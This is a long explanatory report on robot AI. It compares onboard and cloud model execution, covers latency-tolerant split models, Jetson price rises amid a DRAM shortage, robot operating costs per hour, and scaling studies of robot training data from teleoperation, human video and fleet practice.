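A home robot's cameras record bedrooms, children and post left on the table. If the model runs in the cloud, those images must leave the house. Nvidia presents privacy as an advantage of running models on its Jetson computers, and the argument holds for the model's own calculations. A server in the house would also keep the images private, so privacy is a stronger argument against the cloud than for onboard computing.

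An onboard model doesn't guarantee privacy either, because the company may still collect recordings or let its staff operate the robot. Sunday says that Memo doesn't need to learn from people controlling it in customers' homes, and that its training data comes from workers wearing sensor gloves. But 周 reports that people intervened during 0.2% of the working time in the autumn trial. Anyone who controls the robot remotely needs a network connection and, presumably, a view through its cameras.

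A robot in a mine, on a remote farm or in a collapsed building may have no network connection. Chiam and colleagues generally favour datacentres, but accept that the cloud is not an option where coverage is poor. Nvidia reports that a Jetson Orin can already plan a humanoid's body movements without a network, in about 12 milliseconds per pass. That program controls how the robot moves, but a robot working alone in a mine would also need to decide what to do.

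### A slow planner elsewhere and a fast controller on the robot

Different parts of a robot's control need very different response times. *TWIRL #23* (Carr, 2026), an overview of computing for robots, suggests 1 to 10 milliseconds for reflexes, 30 to 100 milliseconds for perception and 1 to 10 seconds for deliberation. A Wi-Fi round trip of 25 milliseconds is far too slow for reflexes, uses much of the time available for perception and is negligible for deliberation.

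Split designs take advantage of this. Chiam and colleagues recommend a two-speed arrangement like Helix's, but with the slow planning model in a datacentre and only the fast action model on the robot. The action model keeps using the old plan until a new one arrives, so a late plan does not stop the arm. They expect this to suit robots with open-ended jobs, which need a lot of planning. A machine that repeats one task can run its whole model onboard.

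The hard part is teaching the two halves to work together when the plan's age keeps changing. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, released in August 2026, does this through the training examples:

1. The large model processes two images from the same recording, the current one and one from up to 20 steps earlier.
2. The small model receives each result in turn, always together with the current image.
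3. In both cases, training pushes the small model towards the same correct action for the present moment.

This trains the large model to pass on information that stays valid, such as which task the robot is doing, and the small model to get the rest from the current image.

The researchers tested the result on LIBERO's simulated household tasks with a random delay of up to 40 steps, or two seconds at 20 actions a second. They compared it with VLASH, which predicts only the robot's own position. The percentages are averages over four sets of tasks.

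| Longest delay | VLASH | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| 0.5 s | 56% | 91% |
| 1 s | 13% | 88% |
| 2 s | 2% | 73% |

Giving the robot's side of the model a local view of the scene, through a small vision encoder, raised success from 81% to 94% on one set of tasks with delays of up to half a second. A much larger encoder added less than one percentage point. This is encouraging for cheap onboard hardware, but the experiment did not test any. In the trial with a real arm, the robot's side of the model ran on a workstation with an RTX 5080, a desktop graphics card. A Jetson could probably run such a small network fast enough, but nobody has shown that the whole system works on one.

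Splitting a model this way also requires sending less data than the split that Jiang and colleagues calculated, in which the server had to send about 15 megabytes of intermediate results for every chunk. Here the large model outputs 56 lists of numbers, one for each of seven movement values in each of eight future actions. If each list contains 4,096 16-bit numbers, as is usual for a language model with 7 billion parameters, the total is about half a megabyte.

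### When the connection drops

If the connection fails, a robot controlled entirely from a server can keep moving only until its stored actions run out. With π0.5's chunks of 50 actions at 30 a second, that is at most 1.7 seconds, during which the robot can't react to anything new. A split model can keep working for longer because the part on the robot still receives camera images, but its plan eventually goes out of date. For example, a robot that loses its connection while reaching for a cup may be able to finish the grasp using the old plan, but that plan won't include where to take the cup next. The August study acknowledges that a long disconnection can invalidate even the general information in the plan, and that a real robot would need a local fallback.

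Chiam and colleagues list the safeguards that such a system requires. The robot and the server exchange short, regular messages called heartbeats, and if these stop for too long, the robot treats the link as lost. A staleness limit makes the robot reject commands based on images older than a set age. A latency watchdog detects responses that take too long. Any of these safeguards can hand control to a simple program on the robot, which might hold the arm still or make it put down whatever it is carrying.

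An arm bolted to a table can safely hold still when its connection is interrupted, but a humanoid on a staircase has to keep its balance, so its balance software has to run onboard wherever the planning happens. Moving between Wi-Fi access points also causes brief interruptions, which can last longer than the time allowed for a response. Chiam and colleagues recommend hardware designed to switch faster.

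### What the companies have chosen

Companies with access to much the same chips have reached different decisions.

| Company | Model | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Helix | Entirely on the robot |
| Sunday | Memo's model | On the robot since July 2026 |
| Physical Intelligence | π0.7, 5 billion parameters | One H100 away from the robot |
| Nvidia | DreamZero, 14 billion parameters | Two GB200s away from the robot |
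| Nvidia | Cosmos 3 Edge, 4 billion parameters | Jetson Thor on the robot |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Robotics On-Device | On the robot |

DreamZero is too large to run fast enough on Thor, whereas Nvidia designed the robot-control version of Cosmos 3 Edge to fit in Thor's memory and run without a datacentre. *NVIDIA Puts a 4B World Model on the Robot* reports that this version runs at roughly 15 Hz on Thor, by Nvidia's own measurement. Nvidia sells the processors for both arrangements, so it benefits whichever becomes more common.

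Physical Intelligence made this choice because it does not want to be limited to models that fit on a mobile robot. The size of π0.7 doesn't explain the choice, since it is only slightly larger than π0.5, which Jetson AI Lab shows developers how to run on a Thor without a separate server. The freedom to use larger models is very useful in research, where someone can fix the Wi-Fi, but less useful in a customer's home.

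Although Google DeepMind has local models, Chiam and colleagues predict that it and Nvidia will both run the heavy reasoning on cloud processors and leave a small model on the robot for safety and low-level control. They expect smaller companies such as Sunday to start with onboard models, because their early robots do a narrow range of work. As these companies grow, Chiam and colleagues expect them to move towards whichever mix of onboard and cloud computing is cheapest and most capable.

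## What the chips, memory and robot bodies cost

Nvidia raised prices across its Jetson line in July 2026, and some modules now cost twice as much. This makes it considerably more expensive to run a model on the robot. Whether the computer makes the robot unaffordable depends on the price of the rest of the machine and how many hours the robot works.

### Jetson prices

Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* lists the old and new prices. The prices for modules, the bare computers that manufacturers build into robots, apply to orders of at least 1,000 units.

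| Product | Memory | Old price | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor developer kit | 128 GB | $3,499 | $5,499 | 57% |
| Thor T5000 module | 128 GB | $2,999 | $4,999 | 67% |
| Thor T4000 module | 64 GB | $1,999 | $2,999 | 50% |
| AGX Orin module | 64 GB | $1,599 | $2,999 | 88% |
| AGX Orin module | 32 GB | $899 | $1,799 | 100% |
| Orin NX module | 16 GB | $599 | $999 | 67% |
| Orin Nano module | 8 GB | $299 | $399 | 33% |

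Actual prices vary. A customer on Nvidia's developer forum reports distributor prices of $3,800 and $5,300 for a single T5000 module, depending on the part number (*There are 2 versions of T4000 and T5000 modules*). Nvidia's technical support suggested asking the distributor why the prices differ.

Nvidia did not explain the increase, but memory is the most likely cause. The T5000 has twice as much memory as the T4000 and its price rose by twice as many dollars, so both prices rose by about $15.60 per gigabyte. But the price of the 32 GB Orin module rose by $28 per gigabyte and that of the 64 GB module by $22, so memory may not be the only cause.

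### The memory shortage

Datacentres are buying so much DRAM, the working memory of almost every computer, that other buyers are running short. In TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the research firm Counterpoint estimates that DRAM revenue rose by 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew by about 4%. That implies an average price about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier.

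Robot makers are badly placed to compete for the memory that is left. TrendForce, a market researcher cited in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), says manufacturers are giving priority to server memory. Chiam and colleagues add that most new capacity goes to a type used in datacentre processors, while robot computers need a low-power type. Robots also need more of this memory than they used to. The largest Jetson module has gone from 32 GB to 64 GB to 128 GB over three generations.

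Nvidia is ending sales of four older families of Jetson modules early because their memory has become scarce and expensive, according to CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026). A company that builds robots around one of these modules will have to stock up or redesign its product.

Prices will probably keep rising for a while. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), compound to a DRAM price increase of 8% to 31% over the year. Moving the model to a server doesn't avoid higher prices, since Nvidia has told customers that its AI servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026).

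Robot makers can save money by using less memory. Nvidia reports that two of them, UBTech and Agile Robots, cut their software's memory use by up to 15 GB, which let them replace a 64 GB Orin with a 32 GB one. At the new prices, that saves $1,200 per robot.

Nvidia also plans to sell two smaller Thor modules from early 2027, the 32 GB T3000 and the 16 GB T2000. In *NVIDIA Announces Expanded Jetson Thor Lineup with Mid-Range T3000 and T2000 Modules*, ServeTheHome expects them to cost less than the T4000, but Nvidia has not announced prices. The T3000 could easily hold π0.5 but not the roughly 50 GB of software that a dish-collecting robot needs, whereas a T4000 could hold both.

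### The computer's share of the total

Robots vary in price far more than their computers do. Pohland and colleagues paid about $300 for each of their small SO-101 arms, $2,000 for the wheeled TurtleBot 4 and $25,000 for the Stretch 3. Fortune (2026) reports a price of $13,500 for the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. Bank of America Institute estimates that the parts of a Chinese-built humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025, and that humanoids at the pilot stage cost $90,000 to $100,000.

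The table shows the computer's share of the total if a manufacturer added a Jetson module to each robot. The shares are rough because the last two rows use parts costs instead of selling prices and some of these robots already contain a computer.

| Robot | Cost without the module | Share with a T5000 ($4,999) | Share with a 32 GB Orin ($1,799) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two SO-101 arms | $600 | 89% | 75% |
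| TurtleBot 4 | $2,000 | 71% | 47% |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | 27% | 12% |
| Stretch 3 | $25,000 | 17% | 7% |
| Chinese-built humanoid | $35,000 | 12% | 5% |
| Pilot-stage humanoid | $95,000 | 5% | 2% |

For cheap robots, the computer is the main expense. In *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, a robotics forum discussion, a Jetson user complains that students and hobbyists can no longer afford some boards at the new prices, and asks about alternatives from AMD, Intel and Qualcomm.

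In a humanoid, the joints cost much more than the computer. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* attributes 40 to 60% of the parts cost to actuators, the motor units that move the joints, and 10 to 15% to computing and control. For the $35,000 humanoid, the computing and control share is $3,500 to $5,250, so a T5000 at its new price would just fit. The $2,000 increase in July is about 6% of that robot's parts cost, which reduces the manufacturer's profit but would rarely stop the robot from being built.

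The computer's share of a robot's cost may grow as bodies become cheaper. Bank of America Institute expects the parts of a Chinese-built humanoid to cost less than $17,000 by 2030. If a T5000 still cost $4,999, it would make up at least 29% of the parts cost. *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* (Liao, 2026) reports that competition has already halved the cost of robot hands, although high-precision parts remain harder to make cheaply.

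*China's humanoid robot race, Part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that much of the humanoid industry is still unprofitable, so some companies' low prices may not cover the cost of making and supporting their robots.

### A chip in every robot or one shared processor

A company with many robots can buy fewer chips if the robots share a server. Chiam and colleagues estimated in September 2026 how many robots must share one datacentre processor for it to use less chip-making capacity than a Thor in each robot. The break-even point was about seven robots for chip area and about five for memory.

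The DreamZero test assumed a 10-millisecond round trip and 1.6 seconds of motion per call. Under those assumptions, one B300 could serve at most seven robots, so sharing it saves almost no chip area and only a modest amount of memory.

These figures come from an analyst firm's own model of chip production, and task quality at that speed remains untested. The two options also don't give a robot the same abilities. Pohland and colleagues found that a Thor took about 12 times as long to compute each DreamZero call as the resulting motion would last, so a robot with a Thor would have to run a smaller model.

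A single robot's request to DreamZero fully occupies a B300's arithmetic units, so the processor has to serve robots one at a time. With a smaller VLA such as π0, one B300 could serve more robots, especially if it batched their requests.

But a smaller model also needs less memory on the robot. If each robot carried 32 GB instead of 128 GB, the break-even point for memory would rise from about five robots to about 20. The break-even point for chip area would stay at seven, since the T3000 uses the same chip as the larger Thor modules.

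Chip area is unlikely to be a serious limit soon. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a million robot chips in 2030 would take only about 10,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips), a tiny number compared with datacentre demand. They see memory as a major obstacle. They also point out that Nvidia has little reason to give robots priority when capacity is short, because its gross margin is in the mid-60s per cent on Jetson modules but in the mid-to-high 70s on datacentre processors.

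The price increase makes sharing a server among robots more attractive. A server with eight B300s could control 56 robots running DreamZero. Giving each of those robots its own T5000 module would now cost about $280,000, up from $168,000. Sharing saves money if the server, the network and the small computer each robot still needs cost less than the modules over the robots' lifetime.

The onboard computer has a slight advantage in electricity use. A datacentre processor shared by seven robots draws 170 to 200 watts per robot, while a Thor draws 40 to 130 watts. A shared server reduces the load on each robot's battery but probably uses more electricity overall. It is also useful only where many robots work close together. A household with one robot would have to buy a whole server or rely on a more distant datacentre.

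### What an hour of robot work costs

To see how much the computer matters, suppose a company buys a Stretch 3 for $25,000 and adds a T5000, for a total of about $30,000. The calculation below assumes that the robot lasts four years, works 2,000 hours a year and needs upkeep worth 10% of its price each year. All the wages and charging times that follow are also assumptions.

cost per hour = (price ÷ hours per year) × (1 ÷ lifetime in years + yearly upkeep as a share of the price)

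($30,000 ÷ 2,000) × (0.25 + 0.10) = $5.25

The computer accounts for about 88 cents of the $5.25, and the July price increase accounts for 35 cents. Electricity would add only a few cents. The table shows the cost per hour when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Starting value | Cost per hour if halved | Cost per hour if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total price | $30,000 | $2.63 | $10.50 |
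| Hours worked per year | 2,000 | $10.50 | $2.63 |
| Lifetime | 4 years | $9.00 | $3.38 |
| Yearly upkeep | 10% of the price | $4.50 | $6.75 |
| Price of the computer alone | $5,000 | $4.81 | $6.13 |

Hours of use affect the hourly cost most, because they can vary much more than price between buyers of the same robot. Halving the hours has the same effect as doubling the price. A home robot used 500 hours a year would cost $21 an hour, while a factory robot used 6,000 hours a year over three shifts would cost $1.75 an hour, although it would probably wear out sooner.

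An onboard computer can also raise the cost by shortening the Stretch 3's battery life, from about 6 hours to 2.3 with a heavy load. If charging takes two hours and the robot is needed around the clock, it would work 53% of the time instead of 75%. This would raise the cost per hour of work by about 40%, twice as much as the computer's price does. A company could avoid most of this increase by swapping batteries.

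Fortune reports that the company 1X rents out a humanoid for household use at $499 a month, which gives a rough check on these figures. The rent comes to about $3 an hour if the robot is used 2,000 hours a year, and about $12 an hour if it is used 500. Both are somewhat less than in the example, though the rent may not cover 1X's costs.

### Whether the chip is the obstacle

The example leaves out the people who supervise the robots, who can cost more than the hardware. If a supervisor costs $30 an hour and watches five robots, supervision adds $6 to each robot's hourly cost, which is more than the robot and its computer cost together in the example. If the supervisor watches 20 robots, it adds $1.50. William Blair, an investment bank, expects the operating cost of humanoids to fall below $10 an hour by the early 2030s.

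Supervision could become much cheaper if robots rarely need help. In the autumn trial of Sunday's laundry robot, people intervened during 0.2% of the working time, or about seven seconds an hour. At $30 an hour, those seven seconds would cost about six cents. But the company still has to pay someone to be available, and a remote operator cannot repair a robot's broken hand.

Hardware cost is therefore a strong objection to onboard models for cheap arms and small wheeled robots, at least if they need a Thor. For humanoids, the joints, hands, upkeep and supervision are larger obstacles, and a robot that works at half a person's speed doubles the cost of every job. A better onboard model might save money. In the Stretch 3 example, the T5000 would pay for itself if running the model onboard cut a $30-an-hour supervisor's time by just under two minutes per hour of robot work.

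## Studies of how robot skill grows with data

A robot with a fast, affordable computer still needs a model that can do useful work, and the data to train one is scarce. Each example has to pair camera images with the movements that followed, and the web contains few such recordings.

### Four ways to record movement

Teleoperation gives the most direct examples because it records the robot's own motor commands, but it is slow. It takes two people and yields about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, according to *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026). *HumanScale* (2026) puts the price of even a low-cost station at about $20,000. Operators also don't touch the objects, as the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes, so the recordings don't show how people use touch, such as by tightening their grip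 when something slips.

A large company could afford to collect 100,000 hours of teleoperation data. If each person-hour of work yields 14 minutes of data, this would take about 430,000 hours of labour. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the labour would cost $13 million, and the 107 stations needed to finish in a year would add about $2 million. Varied data is harder to get, because 107 stations record only 107 rooms unless someone keeps moving them.

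Handheld grippers avoid this problem. A person does the task in any shop or home, using a pair of robot-style grippers with cameras attached. According to *EgoLive* (2026), though, the recordings suit particular robot bodies and are less useful for others.

Video of people using their bare hands takes even less labor to collect. One person with a head-mounted camera records about 45 minutes of video per hour and works faster than a teleoperator. *Virtual Try-On* reports 214 completed episodes per person-hour, compared with 38 for teleoperation. But video contains no motor commands, so software has to estimate where the fingers were, and a robot's hand has a different shape from a person's.

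Simulation needs almost no human time. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), a person spent about a minute filming and scanning a task. After 25 minutes of processing, one graphics processor generated 2,000 simulated episodes in about two hours, or one every 3.6 seconds, while a teleoperator needed about 48 seconds per demonstration. Simulation's weakness is physical accuracy. The UC Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, argues that simulation works well for flying and walking but is unreliable for handling objects. Friction and small deformations are hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

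### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's title refers to a comparison between the data used to train vision-language models and the data available for robots. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data that Goldberg knew of amounted to about one year, which many robots had recorded in just under a year. At that rate, recording as much robot data as the vision-language model was trained on would take about 100,000 years.

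The collection rate in this calculation soon went out of date. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist AI reported collecting more than 10,000 hours a week, or about 60 years of recordings a year. Closing the gap would take about 1,700 years at that rate, or about 11 years if the rate doubled every year. However, most of this newer data comes from people wearing or holding devices, whereas Goldberg counted recordings that include robot commands.

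The calculation also assumes that a robot needs as many hours of data as a vision-language model. It may need fewer, since most robot models start from a model already trained on web data, or more, if handling objects is harder than describing them. Scaling studies, which train the same model on different amounts of data, can help settle this.

### Whether the data lacks touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) notes that machine learning succeeded at speech recognition, image labelling and language modelling after engineers had learned to capture and store the signal in a form that preserved what people need from it, such as telephone sound or written words. No such technology exists for touch. Brooks argues that human dexterity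 depends on touch, so a robot that learns only from video will not become dexterous.

The main evidence is an experiment by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson in which a person took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With anaesthetised fingertips, the same person fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks adds that a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of the most sensitive kind, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

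The experiment shows that touch makes people much faster, but the person still lit the match without it. Physical Intelligence's robots have also struck matches, using a model that receives camera images and joint positions. The results therefore support a weaker claim than Brooks's, that a robot without touch will be slower and fail more often at delicate work. That still matters commercially, because slow work raises the cost of each job.

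Some researchers now collect touch data. Brooks describes a device from MIT that attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a person's glove. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes KineDex, in which a person moves the robot's fingers directly while sensors record the contact. KineDex collected data more than twice as fast as teleoperation on two tasks, and a robot trained on its data succeeded in 74.4% of attempts at contact-heavy tasks. *Ego2Real* (2026) combines head-camera video with touch recordings. But the large collections from Xiaomi and Nvidia described below contain only video and hand or gripper positions.

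### What ten times more data buys

Many scaling studies find a power law, in which multiplying the data by a fixed number always divides the failures by a fixed number:

failure rate = k × N^(−a)

N is the number of demonstrations, k is a constant, and the exponent a sets how quickly failures fall. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured the exponent in simulation for an arm that pushes a square peg into a square hole. The exponent was 0.72 with a clearance of 10 millimetres and 0.19 with 4 millimetres.

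If the robot fails half the time and its developers record ten times more demonstrations, the failure rate with the loose peg falls to 10^(−0.72), or 19%, of what it was, so the robot fails in 9.5% of attempts. With the tight peg, the rate falls only to 65% of what it was, so the robot still fails in 32% of attempts. Cutting failures from 50% to 1% would take about 230 times more data for the loose peg and almost 900 million times more for the tight one, which is more than anyone could record, so a tight fit needs another solution.

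Better sensors are one way to improve robot skill. Xu and colleagues found that the number of demonstrations required grew faster than exponentially as the clearance approached 2.35 millimetres, a limit that more data could not overcome. Adding a camera to the robot's wrist lowered the limit. This fits Brooks's point that the wrong inputs can limit a robot however much it practises, although the missing input here was a camera view.

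Studies had reported scaling laws for robots before 2026, but with far less data than the 2026 studies used. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of 327 papers that found rough power laws in data, model size and computing. It also cites another 2025 study, in which robots improved as they trained with more varied rooms and objects, while extra demonstrations in familiar rooms soon stopped helping.

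### Xiaomi-Robotics-1

In July 2026, the electronics company Xiaomi released a robot model trained in two stages, which the technical report *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes. In the first stage, the model learned from more than 100,000 hours of recordings made with handheld grippers. Labelling these by hand would have taken too long, so another AI model described how the scene changed in each short clip, completing the whole collection in about two weeks. In the second stage, Xiaomi's model learned to control robots and follow ordinary instructions, using about 10,000 hours of data. According to the project page, Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the gripper recordings cover more than 1,700 settings, and over 7,200 hours of the second-stage data came from robots in real homes.

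The researchers used only 20,000 of the 100,000 hours for their scaling experiments, to save computing. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on different shares of this data and measured how far its predicted movements were from the recorded ones. The error fell with each increase in data. With 5,000 hours or less, the error began to rise again late in training, a sign that the model was memorising its examples.

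They then gave every version the same second stage and tested each one on real robots, which had to store shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa in rooms new to the robots.

| Gripper data in the first stage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

Lower prediction error therefore went with higher task success. This matters because prediction error is quick to measure, while testing robots takes days. However, Xu and colleagues chose not to rely on prediction error because it did not always track success in their simulated tasks.

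The last doubling added six percentage points, which may be only about three more successful attempts. The report gives success rates of 58%, 75% and 92% for shoe storage with models of different sizes, which match 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts. If the other tasks had as many attempts, each overall percentage is based on about 50 attempts.

As training data grew from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25%. This fits a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, which means ten times more data would halve the failure rate. If the trend continued, the success rate would reach about 85% at 100,000 hours and 99% at roughly 900 million hours, or about 100,000 years, which happens to match Goldberg's figure.

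Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain. With an exponent of 0.4, the same goal would take 63 million hours, or about 7,000 years. *Physical AI* warns that tests on real robots involve too few attempts to measure an exponent precisely. Still, on either estimate, adding first-stage data is a very slow way to make a robot reliable. Training on the specific task is much faster. The complete model succeeded in 75% of attempts at four new tasks after an average of less than ten hours of demonstrations per task, compared with 40% for π0.5.

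### Generalist's GEN models and the size of the model

Generalist AI has reported the highest success rates from this kind of training. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces. Prediction error followed a power law, though the text doesn't give the exponent. In blind comparisons on real robots, versions with more pretraining succeeded more often. The quality and variety of the data mattered more than its volume.

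Generalist AI followed this in April 2026 with GEN-1, which had learned from half a million hours of data. The first stage of training used only recordings from wearable devices and no robot data. The company then used about one hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | No first-stage training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
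| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The increase in data cannot explain the whole improvement. The dataset grew by a factor of about 1.9 while average failures fell from 36% to 1%. For data alone to explain this, the failure rate would have to fall with almost the sixth power of dataset size. Generalist also changed the model, the training method and the software that runs the model, and added reinforcement learning. GEN-1 is good evidence that a robot can do some simple tasks very reliably with little data from the robot itself, but weak evidence about how much more recordings contribute. The company says not all the tasks it tried reach 99% success.

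The latest version needs even less preparation. In Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026), a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds led to a 59% success rate across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. After very brief training on five minutes of demonstrations, success rose to 83%. If these results hold outside the company's own tests, teaching a robot a new simple task will take very little data, although the first-stage training remains enormous.

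How large a model must be to benefit from the data also matters for onboard computing. In the GEN-0 experiments, models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as training continued, while those with 7 billion kept getting better. Xiaomi's models with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters succeeded in 61%, 75% and 79% of attempts, so the last doubling in size added only 4 percentage points. By the roofline method, a Jetson Thor needs at least about 54 milliseconds per call to read the weights of the middle model and 119 for the largest. With 20,000 hours of data, a model that a Thor could run fast enough was almost as good as one twice its size. The larger model's advantage may grow with more data.

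### Learning from video of people

Goldberg considered it extremely difficult to extract precise movements from ordinary video. Nvidia researchers found that imprecise ones help if there are enough of them. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, used 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras in homes, shops and workshops. The software processed it as follows:

1. It tracked 21 points on each hand and the motion of the camera.
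2. It calculated how the wrist moved, ignoring movements of the head.
3. It converted the finger positions into angles for the 22 joints of a robot hand.

The model learned to predict these wrist and finger movements. The researchers then gave it about 100 teleoperated demonstrations for most of the test tasks, which included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. With 1,000 hours of video the robot completed an average of 30% of each task, and with 20,000 hours it completed 71%. The published formula for the prediction error is

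L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

where L is the error and D is the amount of video. Zheng and colleagues define D in hours, but that would make the error negative above about 3,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 with 1,000 hours to 0.015 with 20,000. Each tenfold increase removes about 0.007, and the line would reach zero at about 3 million hours. Because a real error can't reach zero on noisy data, the improvement has to slow down before then.

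Other groups have found similar trends. *IronMind* (2026) reports that prediction error fell steadily as data grew from 250 to 10,000 hours, and *Motus2* (2026) reports the same trend up to 20,000 hours. The best-controlled experiment is in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), which varied human video from zero to 7,831 hours but kept the robot data and the number of training steps fixed. Success on real robots rose with every increase, so the video itself must have helped.

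These results also partly answer Brooks, since a robot can evidently learn some finger skills without recordings of touch. In *Motus2*, a robot that learned from human video and some robot data screwed in a light bulb in 18 of 20 attempts, while π0.5 failed every time. But in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), which tested 20 kinds of skill with models trained on 300 to 30,000 hours of data, the robots failed all 240 attempts to work a zip. GEN-1.5 can open a zipped pencil case, so this failure doesn't prove that zips require touch.

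Small experiments suggest that human video can be more useful per minute than teleoperation. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a robot succeeded in 95% of attempts after learning from 30 minutes of human video, compared with 65% after 30 minutes of teleoperation. The people in the videos moved more smoothly and were rarely idle. However, the comparison probably favours human video because the method was designed for it.

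The table estimates how ten times more data would affect failures in three studies, assuming a power law between the smallest and largest datasets. For *EgoScale*, "failures" means the share of the task left unfinished.

| Study | Data | Failures | Failures left after ten times more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | 2,500 to 20,000 hours | 47% to 25% | 50% |
| *EgoScale* | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | 70% to 29% | 51% |
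| *GE-Act 2.0* | 300 to 30,000 hours | 83% to 56% | 82% |

*GE-Act 2.0* tested the widest range of skills, in situations unlike those in training, and its models improved most slowly with more data. The models did not all get the same amount of computing, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. If this slower rate is typical of open-ended work, a robot that can do almost anything in a house is much further away than one that can do four household tasks.

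### Learning from practice

More demonstrations eventually stop helping with a particular task. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) studied clothes folding. Success rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120, then stayed at about that level with 160. The remaining failures began in situations that skilled operators never get into, such as a sleeve the robot had crumpled. Expert demonstrations don't show how to recover from the robot's mistakes, so examples of recovery can only be collected after the robot has made them.

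In reinforcement learning, the robot learns from such attempts by receiving a signal for success or failure and changing its behaviour to succeed more often. In *π∗0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence combined this with corrections from people, who took over when the robot went wrong. A second network estimated how promising each situation was, so the model could learn which actions had improved the robot's chances. This roughly halved failures in espresso making, laundry folding and box assembly, and more than doubled the number of times per hour the robot completed some of the harder tasks.

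*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to groups of robots by pooling the experience of 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot. One shared model learned eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea, and reached an average success rate of 95%. It typically needed only a few hours of practice. The biggest gains came in tasks that last three to five minutes, where early mistakes have time to accumulate.

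*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots and reduced the need for people further. The robots first learned from demonstrations and human corrections. After that, they improved from their own attempts:

1. A person marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the objects.
2. After a failure, the software took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end.
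3. It searched the successful attempts of every robot for the most similar moments.
4. It trained the shared model more often on what the successful robots had done at those moments.

With 96 robots, success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 attempts on two robots that had not supplied any of the data. Failures fell by a factor of 12. At the rate of improvement in the Xiaomi experiments, a reduction that large would take about 4,000 times more first-stage data. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but practice is clearly the faster way to make a robot reliable at one job. Practice at packing phones has not been shown to make a robot better at folding clothes.

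### Whether onboard models would supply the missing data

Goldberg proposes closing the gap by putting robots to work on narrow jobs and saving the data they record. The data improves the robots, which can then take on more jobs and record more data, a loop known as a data flywheel. Goldberg's examples are Waymo's robot taxis and the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded. Ambi's machines together recorded 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages, and the company used the data to develop a machine that stacks packages.

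Fast onboard inference could speed up this loop by letting robots work where the network is too poor for a remote model. The *Fleet Experience* results support the first half of the argument, because larger fleets generally ended up with better models when each robot practised for the same time. Larger fleets also recorded more data in total, so the experiment doesn't show whether 96 robots learn more than 10 robots that practise for longer.

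But the 96 robots ran their model in the cloud, so the strongest evidence that fleets can improve themselves comes from robots without onboard inference. Recording does not require a fast connection either. Pohland and colleagues tested two compressed video rates. At the higher rate, 12 megabits per second, an eight-hour shift produces about 43 GB, which a robot could upload overnight.

A modest fleet of robots could match today's collection efforts. In a 40-hour week, 250 robots would record the 10,000 hours that Generalist collects weekly, and 440,000 robots working 2,000 hours a year could record Goldberg's 100,000 years of data in one year. The recordings would also include the robots' own motor commands and mistakes, which human video lacks. However, most working robots repeat the same task in the same place, and the earlier scaling research found that more data from familiar surroundings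 soon stops helping. The best argument for onboard models is that they could add variety by letting robots work on farms, in basements and in homes with bad Wi-Fi. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

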